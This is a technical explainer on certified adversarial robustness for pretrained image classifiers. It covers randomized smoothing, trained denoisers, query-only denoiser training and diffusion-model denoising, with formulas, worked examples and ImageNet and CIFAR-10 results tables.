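# Denoised smoothing and diffusion models for certifying pretrained classifiers

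## Randomized smoothing and why ordinary classifiers fail under it

Randomized smoothing is a method for proving that an image classifier's answer will stay the same under every sufficiently small change to its input. It classifies many copies of the image, each with fresh random noise added, and returns the most common label. Denoised smoothing extends the method to classifiers that perform poorly on noisy images. A second model, the denoiser, removes noise from each copy before the unmodified classifier labels it. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced the approach with denoisers trained for the purpose. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced those denoisers with a published diffusion model, a kind of image generator trained to remove noise.

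An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The usual measure of its size is the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value in the image. When colour values run from 0 to 1, perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.5 are often enough to push a modern classifier's accuracy close to zero, as Carlini and colleagues note. Many defences looked sound until someone wrote a better attack, whereas a certificate rules out every perturbation up to a stated size, including those from attacks not yet invented.

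According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), exact verification had not scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations, and no certified defence except smoothing had proved feasible on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing works on larger networks because it only requires counting their predictions, not analysing their internals.

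### The smoothed classifier and its certificate

Call the model that receives the noisy copies the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the label that f gives most often under Gaussian noise:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P( f(x + z) = c ), where z ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here σ, the noise level, is the standard deviation of the noise added independently to each colour value. Suppose f returns label A with probability pA on noisy copies of x, and the runner-up label with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A for every input within L2 distance R of x, where

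R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A lower bound on pA and an upper bound on pB will do in place of the true values. Since pB can never exceed 1 − pA, substituting that worst case gives a simpler, one-sided form, valid whenever pA is above one half:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(pA)

Practitioners have settled on the one-sided form. Its bound is only slightly looser, because the votes that do not go to A tend to go mostly to a single other class.

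*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition in a line: a small perturbation can change f's output arbitrarily, but g depends on a whole cloud of points around x, and a small shift cannot change the cloud much. The proof makes this exact by looking for the worst case. Fix a perturbation δ. All that is known about f is that it returns A on at least a fraction pA of the cloud around x. Which classifier with that property would do worst on the cloud around x + δ? An argument of the Neyman–Pearson type, borrowed from the theory of hypothesis testing, shows that it is a linear one, with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. That classifier returns A on the shifted cloud with probability

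Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(pA). Every other classifier with the same pA does at least as well.

If σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, the certified radius is about 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58, where 2.33 is the inverse normal CDF at 0.99. Under a perturbation of size 0.5, the worst-case classifier would still return A on about 63% of the noisy copies. At 0.58 that share falls to half, so the guarantee ends there.

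The bound is tight in that, for any perturbation larger than R, some base classifier has the same probabilities, yet its smoothed version changes its answer. An actual network need not be that classifier, so R is only a lower bound on the robustness of g, and sometimes a very loose one. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g gives the same answer everywhere, but the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

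For denoised smoothing, the most important feature of the theorem is that its proof makes no assumptions about f, including its architecture, smoothness or training method. The theorem therefore still applies when a denoiser D is placed before a pretrained classifier f, so that the votes are f(D(x + z)). The denoiser can also make random choices of its own, because the theorem allows random functions.

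The guarantee applies to the smoothed combination of denoiser and classifier. Salman and colleagues state that the method makes this new pipeline robust, "not the old pretrained classifier f". Anyone who queries the original classifier directly, without the noise, the denoiser and the vote, gets no protection. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, which is much easier than removing the adversarial perturbation.

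### Estimating the radius from samples

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large neural network, so certification estimates it by sampling. The standard procedure, which Cohen and colleagues named CERTIFY, first classifies a small batch of noisy copies of the input, typically 100, to guess the top label. It then classifies a much larger batch of n fresh copies, counts how often that label comes up, and turns the count into a lower confidence bound on pA. If the bound exceeds one half, it goes into the one-sided formula. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

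For any one input, the procedure has a probability of at most α of returning a radius within which g's answer can change, and these papers usually set α to 0.001. Estimating from samples also reduces the certified radius. If 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies agree, the observed share is 0.99, but the 99.9% lower confidence bound is nearer 0.987, so at σ = 0.25 the certified radius is about 0.55 instead of 0.58.

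Certified accuracy at radius r, the figure in nearly every results table in this field, is the share of test inputs that the procedure classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions and wrong answers count as failures, even if the wrong answers are stable. At radius zero, the figure is the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy. These are approximate certified accuracies because a few certificates could be false, but Cohen and colleagues computed a statistical lower bound for one of their ImageNet classifiers and found the difference negligible.

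Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all n copies receive the same label, we can conclude only that pA is at least α^(1/n), at failure probability α. For n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is about 0.9993, whose inverse normal is about 3.20. At σ = 0.25, the certified radius therefore cannot exceed about 0.80, even if the label never changes under noise.

| Noise level σ | Largest possible radius, n = 10,000 | Largest possible radius, n = 100,000 |
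|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 3.20 | 3.81 |

*Ceilings on the certified radius at α = 0.001, from R = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).*

Drawing ten times as many samples raises the ceiling on the certified radius by less than a fifth. The ceiling also explains why certified accuracy in published tables declines gradually and then drops to zero. In the ImageNet results of Carlini and colleagues, who drew 10,000 samples per image, the σ = 0.25 classifier certifies 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 and 0.0% at radius 1.0. Their σ = 0.5 classifier still certifies 38.1% at radius 1.5, just under its ceiling, and none at 2.0. Even a perfect classifier would score zero at those radii, because they exceed the ceiling.

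### How large a certified change is

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them moves each value by about 0.0013. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so this is about a third of the step between levels, too small for anyone to see. The same L2 change concentrated on one value could move it by 127 levels, half the full range. For an L2 change of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues give the equivalents as one pixel changed by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

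The noise is far larger than the adversarial change it protects against. At σ = 0.25, a typical colour value moves by about 64 levels, and the noise over the whole image has an L2 norm of about 97, nearly 200 times the 0.5 that the certificate might cover. The large random change masks the small, carefully aimed one, but the base classifier then has to recognise the picture through the noise.

Image size matters when comparing results. On the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10, a small benchmark with ten classes, a change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image comes to more than two grey levels per value, so certifying the same radius is a stronger result than on larger images. Larger images also remain recognizable under more noise. Cohen and colleagues show that if an image's width and height are doubled and each two-by-two block is averaged before classification, the certified radius doubles, because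 averaging halves the noise.

### Ordinary classifiers under noise

The radius formula can be inverted to find how often the base classifier must label noisy copies correctly. To certify a radius of 0.5, it must be right on about 97.7% of copies at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5, and 69% at σ = 1.0, but the stronger noise makes even these lower shares hard to reach. The noise level therefore trades accuracy against robustness. In the original ImageNet experiments, the classifier smoothed at σ = 0.25 had a standard accuracy of 67%, while the one smoothed at σ = 1.0 had a standard accuracy of only 44% but could still certify 12% of images at radius 3.0.

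Those networks were trained on noisy images, unlike ordinary classifiers. In high dimensions, nearly all the mass of a Gaussian centered on an image lies in a shell at a distance of about σ times the square root of the number of values in the image. Cohen and colleagues observe that at moderate noise levels, the distributions of natural images and noisy natural images hardly overlap. A network trained on clean photographs has therefore had no training on inputs like these, and there is no particular reason for it to label them correctly.

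Salman and colleagues smoothed a standard pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, without a denoiser. The smoothed classifier certified 4% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. For a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images by the method of Cohen and colleagues, they list 52% at that radius, while Cohen and colleagues reported 49%.

| L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
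| ResNet-50 trained on noisy images | 62 (70) | 52 (70) | 45 (62) | 39 (62) | 34 (62) | 29 (50) |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, no denoiser | 32 (49) | 4 (12) | 2 (12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

*Certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent, from Salman and colleagues, with the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy in parentheses. Each column shows the best result for that radius.*

For the ordinary network at radius 0.5, the number in parentheses shows that the smoothed classifier gets only 12% of images right before any adversarial perturbation, so most of the loss is not caused by adversaries. The steep fall between the first two columns probably reflects a change of noise level. Salman and colleagues also used σ = 0.12, which can certify radii only up to about 0.38, so it works for a radius of 0.25 but not 0.5. From radius 1.0 onwards, σ = 0.25 is also too small, and at the stronger noise that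 remains, the ordinary network's accuracy rounds to zero.

Results on CIFAR-10 are similar. An ordinary ResNet-110 certifies 7% of images at radius 0.25 and 3% at 0.5, while one trained with noise certifies 59% and 45%. The ordinary network's smoothed standard accuracy at those two radii is about 10%, which is what guessing would achieve with ten classes.

Training the classifier on noisy images solves the problem, as the upper row of the table shows, but it is inconvenient. Cohen and colleagues found lower certified accuracy whenever the training noise differed from the smoothing noise, with too little training noise apparently worse than too much. Each noise level therefore needs its own network, and one ImageNet network took them about three days to train on four graphics cards. A company that sells image classification may not want to maintain a second, robust version of its model, and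 a customer who can reach that model only through a web interface cannot retrain it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) still describes smoothing as impractical for a pretrained classifier on its own, and presents a denoiser as the workaround.

### The noise in diffusion models

Whatever goes in front of the frozen classifier has to turn a heavily noised image back into something close to a clean one. Diffusion models learn this as a matter of course, and only one fact about their training is needed here. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, describe a forward process that corrupts an image over a long series of timesteps. At step t it shrinks the image slightly, by a factor √(1 − βₜ), and adds Gaussian noise of variance βₜ, a small number fixed in advance. Let ᾱₜ ("alpha-bar") be the running product of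 the factors (1 − βₜ) up to step t. All the steps so far then collapse into a single formula:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z, where z ~ N(0, I)

Here x is the clean image and xₜ is the noisy one. The quantity ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first timestep, where xₜ is almost identical to x, to nearly 0 at the last, where xₜ is almost pure noise. During training, the model receives xₜ and the timestep t for randomly drawn images and timesteps, and learns to recover x. In practice, most models predict the noise z instead, which is equivalent because subtracting the predicted noise from xₜ and rescaling gives an estimate of x.

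Dividing xₜ by √ᾱₜ gives the clean image plus Gaussian noise, the same form as the inputs randomized smoothing produces. Each noise level corresponds to a timestep.

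## Training a denoiser for a frozen classifier

Placing a noise-removing network in front of a pretrained classifier predates denoised smoothing by two years. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) wanted to certify an ImageNet model without retraining Inception-v3, a large image classifier, from scratch. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, with random noise injected after its first layer, and fed its output to Inception. The combined model labelled 68.3% of clean images correctly, down from 77.5% for Inception alone. It certified 59% of images, but only against changes with an L2 norm below 0.09.

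That radius is small partly because the certificate relied on differential privacy, which limits how much a small change in the data can affect a randomized computation. The later formula of Cohen and colleagues gives a much larger radius for the same votes. After joining the two networks, Lecuyer and colleagues froze the autoencoder and trained the classifier, Inception, for another 20,000 steps so that it adapted to the autoencoder's output. Salman and colleagues instead froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser. For this to work, they also had to change what the denoiser learns, because the earlier autoencoder had learned only to reconstruct images.

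### Removing known noise instead of an attack

Salman and colleagues list several earlier defences that tried to remove adversarial perturbations from images, and attackers broke all of them. Some defences cropped and rescaled the image or reduced its colour depth, others used autoencoders to reconstruct a clean image, and one trained its denoiser with guidance from the classifier. An adversary who knows the denoiser can search for perturbations that it fails to remove.

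In denoised smoothing, the denoiser only has to handle the Gaussian noise that the defender adds, because the radius formula already accounts for the adversary's change. The denoiser can therefore be trained by ordinary supervised learning. The defender adds noise to clean images and trains the denoiser to produce outputs that the classifier labels as it labelled the originals. This gives an unlimited supply of examples, with noise from the same distribution as at test time.

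In the earlier defences, security depended on how well the denoiser worked. In denoised smoothing, a poor denoiser lowers the share of votes for the correct label, so the smoothed classifier makes more mistakes and certifies smaller radii, but the certificates it issues are still valid.

### Training objectives

As before, D is the denoiser and f(x) is the frozen classifier's label for image x. Write F(x) for the classifier's full output, a probability for every class. The usual way to train a denoiser is to minimize the mean squared error (MSE):

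L_MSE = E ‖D(x + z) − x‖², where z ~ N(0, σ²I)

The average is over the training images x and the noise z. This objective doesn't use labels or the classifier, so the same denoiser can be used with any classifier.

Salman and colleagues found that it was not the best choice for certification. Their alternative is the stability loss:

L_Stab = E ℓ_CE( F(D(x + z)), f(x) )

Here ℓ_CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single target label is minus the logarithm of the probability that F assigns to that label. The target is the label F predicts for the clean image. If F gives that label a probability of 0.9 after denoising, the loss is about 0.11, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training passes gradients backwards through the classifier to find how each pixel of the denoised image affects the loss, then through the denoiser to update only the denoiser's weights.

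The certified radius depends on pA, the probability that f(D(x + z)) returns the top label. The stability loss is closely related to pA, because raising F's probability for the clean label on noisy copies tends to raise pA too. Squared error is only indirectly related to pA, since two denoised images can be equally far from the original in pixel terms while only one keeps its label.

Salman and colleagues also combined the two objectives in a method they call STAB+MSE, first training a denoiser on squared error and then fine-tuning it on the stability loss. The first stage takes little compute because it doesn't use the classifier, and it gives the second stage a reasonable starting point.

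A further variant replaces the classifier's own label f(x) with the true label y:

L_Clf = E ℓ_CE( F(D(x + z)), y )

Training the denoiser with true labels worked about as well as training it with the stability loss on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and commercial services, though the stability loss was sometimes slightly ahead. The two losses have different targets only when the classifier mislabels a clean image, in which case the stability loss trains the denoiser to preserve the mistake and the true-label loss trains it to correct the mistake. The results were probably similar because a trained classifier labels most of its training images correctly, so the targets seldom differ. This is useful to a defender who has plenty of images but no labels for them.

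### Uglier images and better certificates

The stability-trained denoisers produce worse-looking images than the MSE denoiser. Salman and colleagues show a picture of an elephant under noise of σ = 1.0. The MSE denoiser returns a plausible elephant, while the one fine-tuned through a ResNet-18 classifier leaves strange artifacts all over the picture, even though it certifies more images.

The losses probably explain most of this. The output that minimizes expected squared error is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how likely each is. Under heavy noise, those images differ in texture and in the exact position of edges, so their average is blurry. A classifier trained on sharp photographs may rely on the texture that the averaging removed.

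The stability loss does not measure how closely the denoised image resembles the original. Any pattern of pixels that moves the classifier towards the right label reduces the loss, even if a person would not recognise the object in it. In this respect, the denoiser's artifacts resemble adversarial perturbations that help the defender. Pixel error, the usual measure of image denoising, is therefore an unreliable guide to which denoiser will give the highest certified accuracy.

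### Certified accuracy with a trained denoiser

Salman and colleagues used three convolutional network designs for image restoration: the published DnCNN and MemNet, and a version of DnCNN with twice as many channels per layer. They tried all three on CIFAR-10 but used only the standard DnCNN on ImageNet because the others would not fit in memory. They suggest that a better denoiser might improve the results.

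Each noise level, from 0.12 to 1.0, required its own denoiser, which was used only at that level. A defence against changes measured by another norm would need denoisers trained on another kind of noise, such as uniform noise for the L1 norm. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) lists the need for a separate denoiser for each type and scale of noise as a drawback of the method.

Certification used 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth as many as Cohen and colleagues used. Training from scratch on the stability loss took 600 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set and required too much compute on ImageNet, so the ImageNet denoiser was trained with MSE for five passes and then fine-tuned on the stability loss for 20.

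Salman and colleagues report results for white-box access, where the defender can compute gradients through the classifier, and black-box access, where the defender can only send it images and read its answers. In the black-box setting, they trained the denoiser using other classifiers because they could not compute gradients through the target classifier.

| L2 radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
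|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet, ResNet-50** | | | | | | |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 62 | 52 | 45 | 39 | 34 | 29 |
| Denoiser, white-box | 50 | 33 | 20 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| Denoiser, black-box | 48 | 31 | 19 | 12 | 7 | 4 |
| No denoiser | 32 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **CIFAR-10, ResNet-110** | | | | | | |
| Classifier trained on noisy images | 59 | 45 | 31 | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| Denoiser, white-box | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
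| Denoiser, black-box | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| No denoiser | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Certified accuracy in percent, from Salman and colleagues. Each entry is the best over the noise levels, denoiser designs and training settings they tried.*

On CIFAR-10 with white-box access, adding the denoiser brings certified accuracy within four percentage points of a noise-trained classifier's at every radius, even though the frozen classifier was never trained on noisy images. In this setting, training the denoiser from scratch with the stability loss gave the best certificates, followed by STAB+MSE and then MSE alone.

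ImageNet is harder. At radius 0.5, the denoiser raises certified accuracy from 4% to 33%, but noise training reaches 52%. At radius 1.5, which calls for stronger noise, the denoiser reaches 6% and noise training reaches 29%. Salman and colleagues observe that the gap widens as the noise increases.

The results for smaller classifiers suggest where the loss arises. At radius 0.5, the certified accuracy of noise-trained networks rises quickly with size, from 36% for ResNet-18 to 44% for ResNet-34 and 52% for ResNet-50. With a white-box denoiser, the same three architectures reach 29%, 32% and 33%. A stronger classifier hardly helps, as expected if the denoiser is the bottleneck, since no classifier can use detail that the denoiser failed to restore. Part of the shortfall may also come from training, because the ImageNet denoisers did not receive the full stability training that worked best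 on CIFAR-10, but these experiments cannot separate the two causes.

### Surrogate classifiers

A customer of a web service cannot pass gradients through the provider's model, but can still train a denoiser with the MSE loss, which doesn't involve the classifier. The stability loss requires gradients through a classifier, so Salman and colleagues used surrogates, which are pretrained classifiers for the same task whose weights are available to the customer. The denoiser learns to preserve the surrogates' labels, in the hope that it will also work with the provider's model.

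On ImageNet, fine-tuning the denoiser through a single surrogate worked well for defending ResNet-50 as a black box. Using ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 as the surrogate gave roughly the same certified accuracy, 31% at radius 0.5, which was only two points below the result with white-box access. This was a favourable case, though, because the surrogates were smaller versions of the hidden model, came from the same software library, and had learned the same 1,000 classes.

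The CIFAR-10 experiments used 14 surrogates of varied design, including VGG, DenseNet and MobileNet networks, and kept ResNet-110 hidden. STAB+MSE did about as well with one surrogate, a Wide-ResNet, as with all 14, but training on the stability loss from scratch needed the full set, especially at high noise levels. A denoiser trained from scratch with a single surrogate can produce patterns that only that network responds to, whereas the fine-tuning in STAB+MSE starts from natural-looking images and probably does not stray far from them.

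Even with 14 surrogates, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 41% to 20%. On CIFAR-10, the black-box denoiser does little better than a constant answer from radius 0.75 onwards. A classifier that always answered "cat" would be right on a tenth of the test images and would never change its answer, so it would certify 10% at every radius that the sample size allows. The black-box denoiser certifies 15% at radius 0.75 and 10% at radius 1.5, where the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy is 16%. A constant answer would certify only 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the black-box figures there do not have this problem.

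### Four commercial services

Salman and colleagues then applied the method to four image-recognition services whose models are secret: Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. Each service returns a list of labels with confidence scores. They treated the highest-scoring label as the service's answer, which let them apply smoothing to the service as a classifier without changing its model.

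"Denoised Smoothing: A Provable Defense for Pretrained Classifiers" tested commercial image classification services on 100 random images from the ImageNet validation set. Each service received 100 copies of every image, which had been noised, mostly at σ = 0.25, and then denoised. One denoiser was trained only on mean squared error (MSE), and three others were also fine-tuned through a surrogate classifier, either ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or ResNet-50. Every service certified more images with either kind of denoiser than without one. The fine-tuned denoisers matched or beat the MSE denoiser, even though their surrogates presumably had little in common with the commercial models.

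The small number of samples limits what these certificates can cover. With n = 100, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.25, the ceiling on the radius is

With a noise level of 0.25, 100 noisy samples per image and a failure probability of 0.001, the largest radius that could be certified was 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/100)) ≈ 0.25 × 1.50 ≈ 0.375, which required all 100 answers to match. No image could therefore be certified at radius 0.5, the radius most often quoted for ImageNet, however good the denoiser. Certifying an image at any radius required at least 66 matching answers.

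Budget limited the tests to 100 noisy copies per image. Even so, testing one denoiser at one noise level took 10,000 queries per service. Certified accuracy rose in a further test on Azure with 1,000 copies per image, which raises the largest certifiable radius to about 0.62. Each of the 100 test images counts for one percentage point, so small differences between denoisers or services could easily be due to chance.

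Treating only the top label as the answer may also understate what smoothing can certify here. A tagging service might give "dog" and "animal" nearly equal scores for the same picture. If noise swaps their order, the vote splits between them and the certified radius shrinks, even though both labels are acceptable.

### Training from queries alone

To use surrogates, the defender must know what the hidden model does and have similar models. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?* that this is often unrealistic, for instance in medical imaging, where an outsider may not know which surrogate would be suitable. They instead trained the denoiser using only the hidden model's outputs for queries.

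The method rests on zeroth-order optimization, which estimates gradients from function values. The gradient of the stability loss has two parts: how the denoiser's weights affect the denoised image, and how the denoised image affects the classifier's output. The defender can compute the first part exactly, since the denoiser is the defender's own. For the second, the defender nudges the denoised image in a random direction, queries the classifier again and sees how much the loss has changed. Averaged over q random unit directions uᵢ, the estimate at a denoised image w is

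(1/q) Σᵢ (d/μ) [ ℓ(w + μuᵢ) − ℓ(w) ] uᵢ

where μ is a small step size and d is the number of values in the image. The classifier must return probabilities for this to work, because a bare label would almost never change under such a small step.

The variance of the estimate grows in proportion to d/q. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values, and with q = 192 queries per estimate the training largely failed. The resulting system certified 5.1% of images at radius 0.5, against 30.2% for a denoiser trained with true gradients. Nudging each value in turn gives a far steadier estimate, but it takes 3,072 queries per image at every training step.

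Zhang and colleagues reduced the dimension instead. Their system, ZO-AE-DS, places an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. The encoder compresses the denoised image into 192 numbers, and the decoder expands them into an image again. They first trained the autoencoder to reproduce clean images, then froze the decoder and treated it as part of the hidden model. This meant estimating gradients in only 192 dimensions, few enough to perturb one at a time. Training then updated the denoiser and the encoder together and minimized a weighted sum of squared error and the stability loss, whereas Salman and colleagues used a two-stage recipe.

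On CIFAR-10, the new method raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 5.1% to 35.5%, compared with 30.2% for the gradient-trained denoiser. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage. Part of the gain comes from the added autoencoder, which raises accuracy from 30.2% to 38.5% even when true gradients are available. The 30.2% baseline is also weak, since Salman and colleagues reported 41% for white-box denoised smoothing of the same architecture. The noise level is slightly uncertain because the paper gives the variance as 0.25, which would mean σ = 0.5, but its accuracies fit σ = 0.25 better.

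The autoencoder's weakness is clearer on larger images. On a 10-class subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compressed each image about 130-fold, from 150,528 values to 1,152. Even with true gradients, adding the autoencoder lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 68.9% to 53.6%. Replacing the true gradients with query-based estimates lowered it to 43.1%.

*DeepZero* (2023) removes the autoencoder and perturbs the denoiser's weights instead. Because a denoiser has too many weights to test one by one, it first trains the denoiser normally on squared error, then uses queries to fine-tune only the last layer. With the same budget of 1,152 queries per gradient estimate, it reached 61.8% on the 10-class task.

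| Training of the denoiser | CIFAR-10 | 10-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| True gradients | 30.2 | 68.9 |
| True gradients, with autoencoder | 38.5 | 53.6 |
| Queries only, no autoencoder | 5.1 | not listed |
| Queries only, with autoencoder (ZO-AE-DS) | 35.5 | 43.1 |
| Queries only, last layer of denoiser (DeepZero) | not listed | 61.8 |

*Certified accuracy in percent at L2 radius 0.5, from Zhang and colleagues and DeepZero. The ImageNet column covers ten classes and is not comparable with results on all 1,000.*

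*DeepZero* does not include the MSE denoiser before fine-tuning in its comparison. That denoiser needs no queries, so it is unclear how much of the 61.8% is due to the queries.

At 192 queries per image, query-only training takes nearly ten million queries for one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Zhang and colleagues trained for 600 passes, which comes to almost six billion. A surrogate-trained denoiser requires none. Query-only training therefore makes sense when a model's owner will allow unlimited queries but will not share the weights, and makes little sense for a customer who pays by the query. *DeepZero* also acknowledges the high query count as a limitation of its own approach.

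Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, kept the query-based training but changed the denoiser to a U-Net, a network that processes the image at several resolutions and carries fine detail across through shortcuts. They also added two loss terms that pull the classifier's outputs on denoised images towards its outputs on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 they report 42.9% certified accuracy, compared with 33.2% for ZO-AE-DS and 18.2% for surrogate training in the same set of experiments. Without the added loss terms, the U-Net system certified 36.0%, so those terms account for more of the improvement over ZO-AE-DS than the U-Net does, although Verma and colleagues credit the architecture. They also tried a diffusion model as the denoiser. It beat DnCNN and MemNet but not their U-Net, and they suggest that its repeated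 additions of noise may have made the query-based gradient estimates unstable.

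## Certifying ImageNet with an off-the-shelf diffusion model

Each of Salman and colleagues' denoisers worked at only one noise level, whereas a single diffusion model learns to remove noise of every strength, well enough to generate whole images. Carlini and colleagues put a published diffusion model in front of a much stronger classifier than ResNet-50 and certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with the previous best of 57% by any method. Lee (2021) had tried a similar idea a year earlier in *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function*, with a weaker generative model and a smaller gain.

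### Lee's score network

Lee's denoiser comes from a score-based generative model, a close relative of the diffusion model. Let p_σ be the distribution of images after the addition of Gaussian noise of level σ. The score of a noisy image y is the gradient of log p_σ at y, which is the direction in which a small change makes the image more probable fastest. The denoiser takes one step in that direction:

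D(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

Lee proves that, with the true score, this output minimizes the expected squared error. The score network therefore has the same target as the plain MSE denoisers of Salman and colleagues, and it is also trained without regard to the classifier. The main differences are the network's design and the range of noise used in training. Lee trained one network for each dataset on 20 noise levels, evenly spaced from 0.05 to 1.0, and used it at every smoothing level.

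Lee used the same classifiers as Salman and colleagues, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10, again with 10,000 noisy copies per image, so the comparison is mostly between denoisers. On ImageNet, Lee certified 41% of images at radius 0.5, against 33% for the denoiser trained through the classifier, and 11% against 6% at radius 1.5. Training the classifier itself on noisy images still certified many more, 52% and 29% at the same radii. On CIFAR-10, the score network was slightly ahead at small radii (60% against 56% at radius 0.25) but fell behind at large ones. At radius 1.5 it certified 6%, less than the 10% that a classifier that always gave the same answer would certify.

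Lee also ran the same score network with several CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that more accurate classifiers certified more images. Lee attributes this to the denoiser not being fitted to a particular classifier. But Salman and colleagues had seen almost no benefit from larger classifiers on ImageNet. If Lee's result carries over to ImageNet, a better general-purpose denoiser would make it worthwhile to use the strongest classifier available, as Carlini and colleagues did. They suspect that Lee's gains were small because the generative models of the time were not good enough.

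### The algorithm

Carlini and colleagues call their method diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS). It needs no new theory, and given the two pretrained models it fits in under 15 lines of code. For an image x with values from 0 to 1 and a noise level σ, the steps are:

1. Stretch the image to the range the diffusion model expects, from −1 to 1, by replacing each value v with 2v − 1.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2σ, which is σ on the original scale.
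3. Look up the timestep t* at which (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ equals (2σ)².
4. Multiply the noisy image by √ᾱ.
5. Give the result and t* to the diffusion model, and take its estimate of the clean image.
6. Classify that estimate with the frozen classifier.
7. Repeat with fresh noise, count the labels, and compute the radius from the counts as in ordinary randomized smoothing.

Step 3 depends only on σ, so the defender does it once rather than for every copy. Step 5 needs only one call to the diffusion model. Carlini and colleagues found that running the model's full gradual process lowers accuracy because it adds details that weren't in the original image.

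The last step is the CERTIFY procedure already described. A user who wants a label but no radius can draw fewer copies and apply a simpler test, which Carlini and colleagues also take from Cohen and colleagues. Under this test, the system abstains if the split between the two most common labels could plausibly have come from tossing a fair coin.

As with any other denoiser, the certificate stays valid however badly the diffusion model performs, because the rescaling and the model are both part of the base classifier.

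### Matching the noise to a timestep

Steps 3 and 4 turn the smoothed image into the kind of input the diffusion model trained on, an image shrunk by √ᾱ with noise of variance 1 − ᾱ. Write s for the standard deviation of the smoothing noise on the diffusion model's scale. Multiplying the smoothed image by √ᾱ shrinks the picture by the right factor, and it turns the noise variance from s² into ᾱs². This is the variance the model expects when

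ᾱs² = 1 − ᾱ, or equivalently ᾱ = 1/(1 + s²)

Timesteps are whole numbers, so generally no timestep satisfies this exactly. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a later system built on DDS, uses the nearest one. With hundreds or thousands of timesteps available, the rounding should matter little.

The value of s is easy to get wrong because certified radii and noise levels in this field refer to images scaled from 0 to 1, while these diffusion models use images scaled from −1 to 1. Converting to the wider range doubles the noise, so s = 2σ.

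| σ, images from 0 to 1 | s, images from −1 to 1 | ᾱ | Image shrinks by √ᾱ | Position in a cosine schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 30% |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 70% |

*Values computed from ᾱ = 1/(1 + 4σ²). The last column is (2/π) arctan(2σ), which leaves out a small offset in the schedule.*

The last column uses the cosine schedule, which Nichol and Dhariwal recommend for setting how fast ᾱ falls. Carlini and colleagues give a closed-form formula for t* under that schedule. For any other schedule, a numerical search will find t* because ᾱ only decreases. Even the strongest of the three noise levels falls well short of the final timestep, where nothing of the image remains.

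Take a single colour value of 0.6 at σ = 0.25, and suppose that the noise adds 0.3, which is 1.2 standard deviations. On the diffusion model's scale, the clean value is 0.2 and the noisy one is 0.8. Multiplying by √0.8 gives 0.716. The model now predicts how many standard deviations of noise the value contains. If it predicts 1.1 instead of 1.2, its estimate of the clean value is

(0.716 − √0.2 × 1.1) / √0.8 ≈ 0.25

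or 0.625 on the original scale. The noise moved the value by 0.3, and one call to the model has brought it back to within 0.025.

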